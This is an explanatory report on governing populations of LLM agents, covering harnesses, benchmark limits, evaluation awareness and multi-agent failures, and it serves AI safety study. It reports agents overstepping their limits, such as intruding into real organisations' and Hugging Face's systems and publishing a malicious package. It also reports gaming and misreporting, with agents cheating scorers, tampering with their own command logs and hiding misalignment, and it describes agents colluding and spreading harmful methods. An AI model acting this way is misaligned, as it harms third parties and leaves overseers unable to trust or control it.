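# Governing LLM agents in large-scale deployment: from model alignment to institutions, monitoring and standards

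## What an LLM agent is, and the case for governing systems of them

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and act on it. In 2025 and 2026, companies and private users began to run such agents in large numbers, with access to code, calendars, browsers and sometimes money. Developers train each model to behave well, but it is an open question whether that is enough when many agents act in the same places, for different people, and on one another's output. Some researchers think it isn't, and that the environments in which agents act also need governing.

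### The loop and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from other systems by their loop of planning, acting and observing. An agent can observe what its last action did and try something else. Under this definition, a model that answers a single prompt is not an agent, and neither is a fixed workflow that calls a model.

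The model only produces output, mostly text. The harness is the software that runs the loop. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back as new input, and can pause to ask a person for approval. Tools are functions the harness can call, such as a web search or a payment. Memory is stored text that the harness can feed back to the model at a later step. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw all supply a harness, tools and memory for a model, and the same model can behave differently in each.

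Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week because it clashes with a meeting. The harness sends the model this message, a list of the available tools and a note from memory that the user prefers mornings. The model returns a request to read the calendar, and the harness runs it and passes back the entries. With the free mornings now in its input, the model returns a request to open the clinic's booking page, which shows a slot on Tuesday at nine. The harness may then wait for the user to approve the booking, unless the user has switched such pauses off. When the harness submits the booking, the page reports that somebody else has just taken the slot. A simple script would fail here, but the agent's next input contains the error message, and the model proposes Thursday instead. The loop repeats until the page shows a confirmation, and a final call updates the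 calendar entry.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts the tools in such a chain into three kinds. Perception tools read data (the calendar), reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent (the booking). An agent's tools limit what it can do, while its autonomy depends on how someone configures it. Without a browser tool, the agent could only have told the user which mornings were free. The browser also creates a risk, because text on the clinic's page enters the model's input alongside the user's request. An outsider who plants instructions on that page may get the agent to follow them, an attack called prompt injection.

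Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" as shorthand for output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, and make no claim about understanding or intent.

### Alignment, and what a benchmark leaves out

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as the research programme that tries to make AI systems behave in line with the intentions, preferences and values of their designers and, more broadly, of the people who use them or are affected by them. Most of this work is done on the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method, people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also write principles and train the model to follow them.

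*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Only alignment with values requires a system to tell right from wrong. An agent that moves a dentist's appointment when asked has followed an instruction, but alignment with values is more demanding and would also require it not to lie about a toothache to get an earlier slot.

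Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known tools and a scorer. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, allows either 15 or 50 steps per task and reports accuracy. With 15 steps, the model Qwen3-VL reached 25.4% using only the graphical interface and 31.3% when it also had tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Even under laboratory conditions, then, a score reflects both the model and the particular tools it was given.

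Deployment removes most of the benchmark's controls. Users can ask for anything, and the agent acts on live accounts, so a wrong click can lose someone a real appointment. Strangers write the web pages it reads. It may be dealing with another agent, and nobody scores the outcome unless a person happens to check it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how agents perform in tests with how people use them. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, while Claude Code's measures elapsed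 machine time. METR's agents also worked without human interruption or real consequences, and such a test cannot show how people will use an agent.

### How people and organisations used agents in 2026

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns in mid-2026. Inside organisations, staff use coding assistants, research agents and booking assistants, whose output a person can check or, in the case of code, a machine can test. Organisations are far more cautious with customer-facing agents, which typically turn submitted documents into structured data, or answer queries from a procedure handbook and refuse when they find no relevant source.

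Deliberately designed systems of many agents were rare. Coding agents do start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, and agents that serve different employees can interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase. But Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. In customer service, one agent may pass a case to a specialist agent, but it hands over the full context and often only one agent is active at a time. A Deloitte survey of 501 business leaders, which Inc. Russia reported in November 2026, is consistent with this. About 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, while 43% were expanding their use and 42% were still testing a few.

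Consumers can install an AI agent without clearance from a compliance department. Some of these agents, such as OpenClaw and Hermes, are built for open-ended requests and have a great deal of freedom to act. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the start of the year, ordinary people began to let OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code manage their calendars, handle files and control browsers. These users may not have been so ordinary, though. According to Inc. Russia, Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, said that technically skilled users took to OpenClaw quickly but everyone else found it too complicated.

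Consumer agents reach organisations anyway. Reid and colleagues report that these agents have started to appear as "users" of customer-facing services, and employees bring them to work. In a Google Workspace survey covered in Exame's *Agentes de IA já fazem parte da rotina de 59% dos profissionais* (2026), 38% of Brazilian professionals used personal agents during working hours, often outside the systems their employer had approved.

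Agents also seem to be shifting from looking things up to taking actions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) supports its call for monitoring with Stein's finding that the share of "action" tools among those agents use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein gathered 177,436 tools from public MCP servers (small programs that each offer agents a bundle of tools), had a language model classify them, and weighted them by downloads.

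This finding is narrower than it sounds, because a download shows only that somebody installed a package, and the agent may never have called it. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data, counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, and could not see private tools or the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the numbers might mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools make up 36% of published tools when downloads are ignored. Still, the trend is steeper among tools from registered companies, where the action share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer account for much of the trend. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files. Payment tools are an exception worth watching, since Stein counted 47 servers able to execute payments in January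 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

Developers hold better data on use, though only for their own products. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's records in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. An online account of the study, also called *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), gives figures for June. Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, against 17.3% of organisational users. Yet Codex generated 63.3% of enterprise users' output tokens (the word fragments that models produce) across Codex and ChatGPT, so a minority of users accounted for most of the output. In July OpenAI estimated that Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, had more than 10 million weekly users, but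 The Next Web (2026) noted that nobody had audited the figure.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that nearly half were for software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. These figures are reassuring but uncertain. Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could also examine only single calls, not whole sequences, and could not distinguish real use from tests.

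In the same data, supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening. This approach suits software because people can test code before they release it. Among Anthropic's other customers, humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

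### Four practices of system-level governance

System-level governance means shaping what agents do through what surrounds the model: permissions, monitoring, incentives, rules, and the people and organizations responsible for the agents. Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder to sustain when agents interact.

Attribution means establishing which agents and which principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf agents act) caused an outcome. With one agent, this is record-keeping. But suppose a user's agent cancels a dentist's appointment because the clinic's agent sent a wrong message, and the clinic's agent had relied on a third company's scheduling agent. An investigator must then reconstruct the sequence of events from logs that three parties hold. There may be no single faulty agent, since agents together can produce behaviour that none of them shows in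 isolation.

Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts only within the mandate a principal has given it. Delegation complicates this, because an agent that can start other agents should generally pass on only part of its own permissions, and somebody has to keep track of the new agents until they shut down.

Oversight keeps agents' activity visible so the people responsible can understand it and intervene. It fails when actions come too fast for a reviewer to read or in a form the reviewer cannot follow. Both become more likely as the number of agents grows. Evaluation checks whether the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose, before deployment and for as long as they run.

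Organisations that manage people already limit each employee's permissions, keep audit trails and prevent whoever starts a large payment from also approving it. Reid and colleagues think these practices will partly carry over to agents. However, an error among agents can spread before any human reacts, copies of an agent share its flaws, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter a program that exists only for the length of a task.

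### The argument

The case for system-level governance comes down to three claims.

1. Tests before release do not settle how an agent behaves in use.
2. Agents that are acceptable alone can do harm together.
3. No single organisation can see or stop the whole.

If they hold, model-level alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

Pierucci and colleagues make the fullest case for governing systems of agents, building on an agenda that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call "distributional AGI safety". They cite evaluations in which models behaved well when tested but pursued other goals elsewhere. They also cite market simulations in which LLM agents divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. Each agent pursued the goal its operator had set, and the harm came from their combined behavior. Pierucci and colleagues propose public rules and sanctions for agents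 as a complement to RLHF, and write that safety training remains crucial.

Others make a similar case. Zeng and colleagues conclude from a survey of more than 200 publications that value alignment is a matter of systemic governance as well as a technical task. Reid and colleagues argue that some failures arise from interactions between agents, and that inspecting agents one at a time cannot reveal them. They also argue that an organisation has fewer controls available as its agents begin to deal with other people's agents, and add that governing a single agent is itself an unsolved problem. Anthropic, despite its commercial interest in trusting its own tests, accepts that evaluations before release cannot fully capture what an agent does in practice, which depends on the model, the user and the product together.

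Pierucci and colleagues rely heavily on the contested idea that capable models acquire goals of their own and deceive people in pursuit of them. Reid and colleagues make a stronger argument because it holds even if agents have no hidden goals, as long as they are unreliable in ordinary ways and their owners have different interests.

Work on the model still matters because many agents run on the same few models. Stein notes that an alignment failure in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. Improvements to the model also reach all of those agents.

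The three claims also support different remedies, and someone can accept one without the rest. If the only problem is that tests before release fall short, a developer can respond by monitoring its own product. Harm from interaction between agents is harder to handle this way, because it may continue after any one agent is repaired, but an organisation that ran all the agents involved could still deal with it alone. The case for shared standards, common reporting and public authorities depends on the limits to what one organisation can see and stop.

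Some engineers would rather restrict agents than monitor them, by confining them to sealed-off environments and limiting what they can do. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions alone work only against failures someone foresaw. The objection that better alignment could prevent collusion is harder to answer. The colluding agents in those simulations were aligned with their instructions, but a model aligned with values in the full sense that Zeng and colleagues describe might have refused to collude. It is uncertain whether training can produce such a model, or whether good values would help an agent that sees only its own prices and cannot know what the others are doing.

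How urgent it is to govern systems of agents depends on where deployment is heading. In mid-2026, the agents that organisations ran mostly worked alone on software or narrow tasks, with some human involvement. In March, Stein called the structural risks of large agent populations mostly theoretical.

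## Why tests before release do not settle how an agent behaves in use

Before a release, developers test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and outside evaluators often run their own tests. Even for an agent that works alone, the results may not carry over to use, for four reasons. The deployer may run the model in a different harness, an average score may hide frequent failures, the scorer may reward the wrong thing, and the model may behave differently in a test than in real work.

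### A score belongs to a model in a harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

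The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The testers also used different reasoning effort settings for the two headline scores, but this explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, the score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still reached 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

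OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rises from 13.3% to 38.3% once two settings from OpenAI's own products are on. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use the settings it ships. That is convenient for OpenAI, but also reasonable for anyone who wants to predict how Codex will perform. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies, and a shared interface is better for that. Results from the two setups are easy to confuse. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% from one harness with Sol's 7.8% from the other.

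A company that builds its own harness around Astra can't rely on either number. It also can't assume that the model will behave as it did in tests. METR (2026) believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

### Average success and repeated success

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. METR's time horizons illustrate how much the required success rate matters. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, but 27 minutes at 80% on the same suite of tasks.

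Even an 80% success rate is low for an assistant with access to someone's calendar or bank account. If it handles five tasks a day and its errors are independent, it will get through only about a third of days without an error (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The horizon also averages over many tasks, so two models can have the same horizon even if one succeeds at every task half the time and the other always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. Deployers would much prefer the second model, because they could learn which tasks not to give it.

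Software is a favourable domain too, because a machine can test the output. Reid and colleagues note that agents struggle most where output is harder to check, as in law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, or in long-range planning, where early errors compound. Agents are also sensitive to small changes in prompt wording and lose track of a task over long contexts. A benchmark with fixed prompts and short tasks will miss both problems.

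### What the scorer counts as success

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon changes enormously depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

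| How METR counts a detected cheating attempt | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.

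METR found the model's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had shared the incidents. This suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that traditional tests before release cannot distinguish better behaviour from better concealment, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

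### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It undermines the test if the model then behaves differently. The older worry, which Pierucci and colleagues share, is that models may behave well only when tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. But in the best-documented cases of 2026, models mistook the real internet for a test and behaved worse.

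In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

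The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on in all four of its runs, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

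Anthropic at first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It revised this view in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and had run experiments on the transcripts. In one experiment, Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real, then restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

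Anthropic now thinks that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued the task recklessly. It also admits that it made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. This matters for testing in general because evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying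 to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often deployed models face an impossible task or unclear authorisation.

In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, which was correct in this case. When a model recognises a simulation, testers can't be sure that it would behave the same way in real use, whether it behaved well or badly. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

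### The UK runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

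In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test design was partly responsible. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its intended scope. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not know for certain when the agents recognised that they were acting on the real world, or how far they took it for a fictional scenario.

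The AISI runs and Anthropic's incidents took place during testing, so they show what agents can do but not how often deployed agents do it. Most users do not ask for a cyberattack, and the models they use come with safeguards that these tests lacked. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers it ships would have blocked its three main incidents. Tests can therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in use, not only less dangerous. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

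Milder failures do happen in use. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a study of agents "in the wild" in which one agent deleted and archived large volumes of email against explicit instructions. But a collection of incidents doesn't give a failure rate either, unless someone also counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Where in the system reliability sits

Anthropic had ruled out internet access in the prompt but not on the network. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) examines this kind of difference experimentally. It tests whether a system's supposed inability to take some action comes from the prompt, from what the model has learned, or from a boundary that the model cannot reach.

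Researchers built a simulated mining settlement inhabited by software agents. Whenever an agent attempts an action, a central ledger checks it against the state of the simulated world, then either accepts it or refuses it and gives a reason.

In the first half of the study, Marsden and colleagues kept the inhabitants fixed and changed the settlement's rules of evidence. A tribunal had to explain why parts of the mine had collapsed. Among 107 verdicts on cases of real sabotage, it blamed an innocent inhabitant 44 times. Adding a rule that kept the previous reading alongside each new warning sign reduced this to 4. When the researchers corrupted this record, false accusations rose about tenfold, but the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and was just as decisive, so someone who monitored only those two things would not have noticed the problem.

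In the second half of the study, the researchers kept the ledger fixed and changed the inhabitants. They removed some of the inhabitants' components, stopped and restarted them mid-task, replaced them with a language model, and gave them false testimony. The inhabitants' behaviour changed greatly. In each run where they accepted a particular false claim, they wasted roughly 900 actions on it. Across these runs, the ledger rejected all 5,455 resulting attempts. Five properties that the researchers had specified in advance held in every run, including that the ledger never accepts the same work twice.

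One objection is that these properties held because the researchers designed the ledger to enforce them. Marsden and colleagues reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent, and it is still worth testing whether they do under load. That seems right, but not every property was tested. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have finished a duty, and every claim was true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one.

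A more serious limitation is that none of the agents had an incentive to look for a way around the ledger, whereas agents in AISI's runs kept searching for routes their operators had not intended. The study also covers only one invented world and one substitute model. It shows that some kinds of reliability can persist when the model changes, and a deployer could test for these separately, but it cannot show that a boundary will hold against a capable agent trying to get past it.

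### What tests before release have achieved

People who put model alignment first can point to tests that led developers to change course. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. In late September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing found this problem before release, but the case also suggests that a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

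Tests also help developers repair models. Anthropic reports that AI agents working as automated researchers reduced all ten alignment failures it assigned them. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 further training that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting failure when a task was impossible. That version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

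A developer can also easily dismiss a weak result, as happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with an early form of this boundary training and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving the training out a mistake.

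A test can show that a failure is possible, or that one model does better than another under the same conditions. A result with no failures is weaker evidence, because a model that passes n independent runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n under those conditions, at 95% confidence. For 150 runs, that upper limit is 2%, which would mean about 20,000 failures in a million comparable sessions. The limit applies only to the harness, prompts and safeguards that the testers used.

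Anthropic calls representative alignment tests an open research problem and says it does not rely only on audits before release. It has added monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

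## How agents that pass alone can fail together

The case for governing systems of agents also rests on the claim that agents that are acceptable alone can do harm together. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) goes further, suggesting that even perfect alignment of every model could not prevent collective failure once feedback between agents and shared incentives dominate behaviour. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments. The evidence of collective harm comes from simulations and one large incident, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. The models in that incident also behaved badly individually, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from their acting together.

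### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It intended each agent to work alone.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages agents had sent one another.

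Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, using it as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

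The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weakness. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the following days looking for ways to make the cheat appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at once and received the same scores.

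That work was surprisingly well organised. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' own tasks, choosing agents that were close to the end of their budgets. On 10 July, an agent that was looking for clues about the scorer found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next morning, it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

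According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

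In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. METR used an AI classifier to examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifier detected an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these labels closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate, so Fortune's account was incomplete rather than wrong.

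Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did as a result. One declined to take part. Most carried on, and one explained its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". METR's search found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures among agents by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, their goals differ and they get in each other's way. In collusion, they cooperate in a way that harms others or defeats the system's purpose.

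During the intrusion, the agents sometimes failed to coordinate, even though they had developed rules to prevent this. An agent could place a "hold" on shared files or veto another's plan. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite its hold. A third accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

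Conflict arises easily when agents share a resource. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another agent's jobs were blocking its queue and that its requests to pause them had gone unanswered. Agents can also conflict when each is working properly for its user. Suppose many patients' agents compete for a dentist's appointments, and each reserves three slots as insurance and cancels two at the last minute. The calendar looks full, but the dentist sits idle during the cancelled slots.

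In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of simulated firms that could sell several products. The firms competed by choosing how much of each product to supply, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. Without being told to collude, the firms divided the market, each concentrating on different products.

A simple example shows why this is profitable. Suppose there are two firms and two products, production is free, and the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity supplied. If both firms compete in both products, each firm's best response to the other is to supply about 33 units of each. The price is then about 33, and each firm earns about 2,222 from the two products combined. If each firm takes one product, it supplies 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. Each firm's profit rises by 12.5%, and the price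 customers pay rises by about 50%.

Each decision in such a market can look acceptable on its own. Businesses routinely withdraw from products in which a rival is strong, and the harm appears only when one looks at both firms. Market division is therefore better evidence for the claim than the intrusion is, although it comes from a simulation with few firms and simple rules. Other researchers have since used the same kind of market to test public rules and sanctions for agents.

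### Contagion

An error, an instruction or a habit can also spread from one agent to the next. Bisconti and colleagues describe how this works between language models. One model's output becomes part of another's input, and the second model passes the problem on if it treats that text as an instruction or an established fact. Filters that check each model's conversation with its user may then act too late.

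In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas et al., 2024), groups of models debated questions over several rounds while one member argued for a wrong answer. A single persuasive adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The other models were unchanged, so testing each one alone would not have revealed the drop.

Unlike the adversary in those debates, which was there to mislead, the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion spread harmful methods while trying to help one another. On 9 July, one agent published a technique for falsifying the record of its own commands. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had tampered with their records, and METR eventually found evidence of tampering in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, though it could have missed subtler ones.

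At least three other agents seem to have discovered similar techniques earlier, but theirs did not spread. METR suggests this may be because those agents had not posted easy-to-use code and instructions. If so, the spread depended on what agents published and where, as well as what the model could do.

Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring contagion by how long an error takes to reach half the agents. In the Hugging Face attack, reaching half the agents took hours. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that had taken part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents that never exchange messages can also spread failures through shared software, such as public tool registries.

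### Why copies of one model are not independent

Agents can fail together even without contact, because they run on the same model and share its flaws. An average failure rate does not reveal this correlated failure.

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The company will see about ten failures a day and practically never as many as 30. A small team could deal with them one at a time.

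Suppose instead all the sessions share a flaw that matters on only one day in 1,000, perhaps because a widely used website shows an unusual message. On that day, 1% of sessions fail. The average is still ten failures a day (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001), but the company typically sees none for years and then has 10,000 at once. Its small team can't cope, and neither can the banks, clinics or shops the agents deal with if the failures affect them.

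| Invented example, one million sessions a day | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on a typical day | about 10 | 0 |
| Failures on the worst day in 1,000 | about 20 | 10,000 |

If the company ran a million tests on an ordinary day, it would find no failures. It would then estimate at most three failures per million sessions, using the rule that n clean runs limit the failure rate to about 3/n, when the true long-run average is ten. The rule assumes independent runs, but a million runs on the same day all depend on that day's conditions. To find the flaw, testers would have to vary the conditions that the agents share.

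Shared flaws also weaken the usual remedy of having one agent check another. If three independent reviewers each miss 1% of errors, all three miss a given error one time in a million. If they are copies with exactly the same blind spot, they all miss the same 1%. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes the same point about scientific review by agents. Agreement among agents that share a model or training data may provide little independent evidence.

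METR encountered this problem during its own investigation. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. These agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent, asked about the case, said the first may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but the two reviews were not independent checks, since both came from the same model.

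Copies of a model do not always behave alike, because they receive different inputs and generate text partly at random. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only a minority of its runs. Real populations of agents will fall somewhere between the two columns of the table, and a deployer can't tell where from the average alone.

### The objection that better models would be enough

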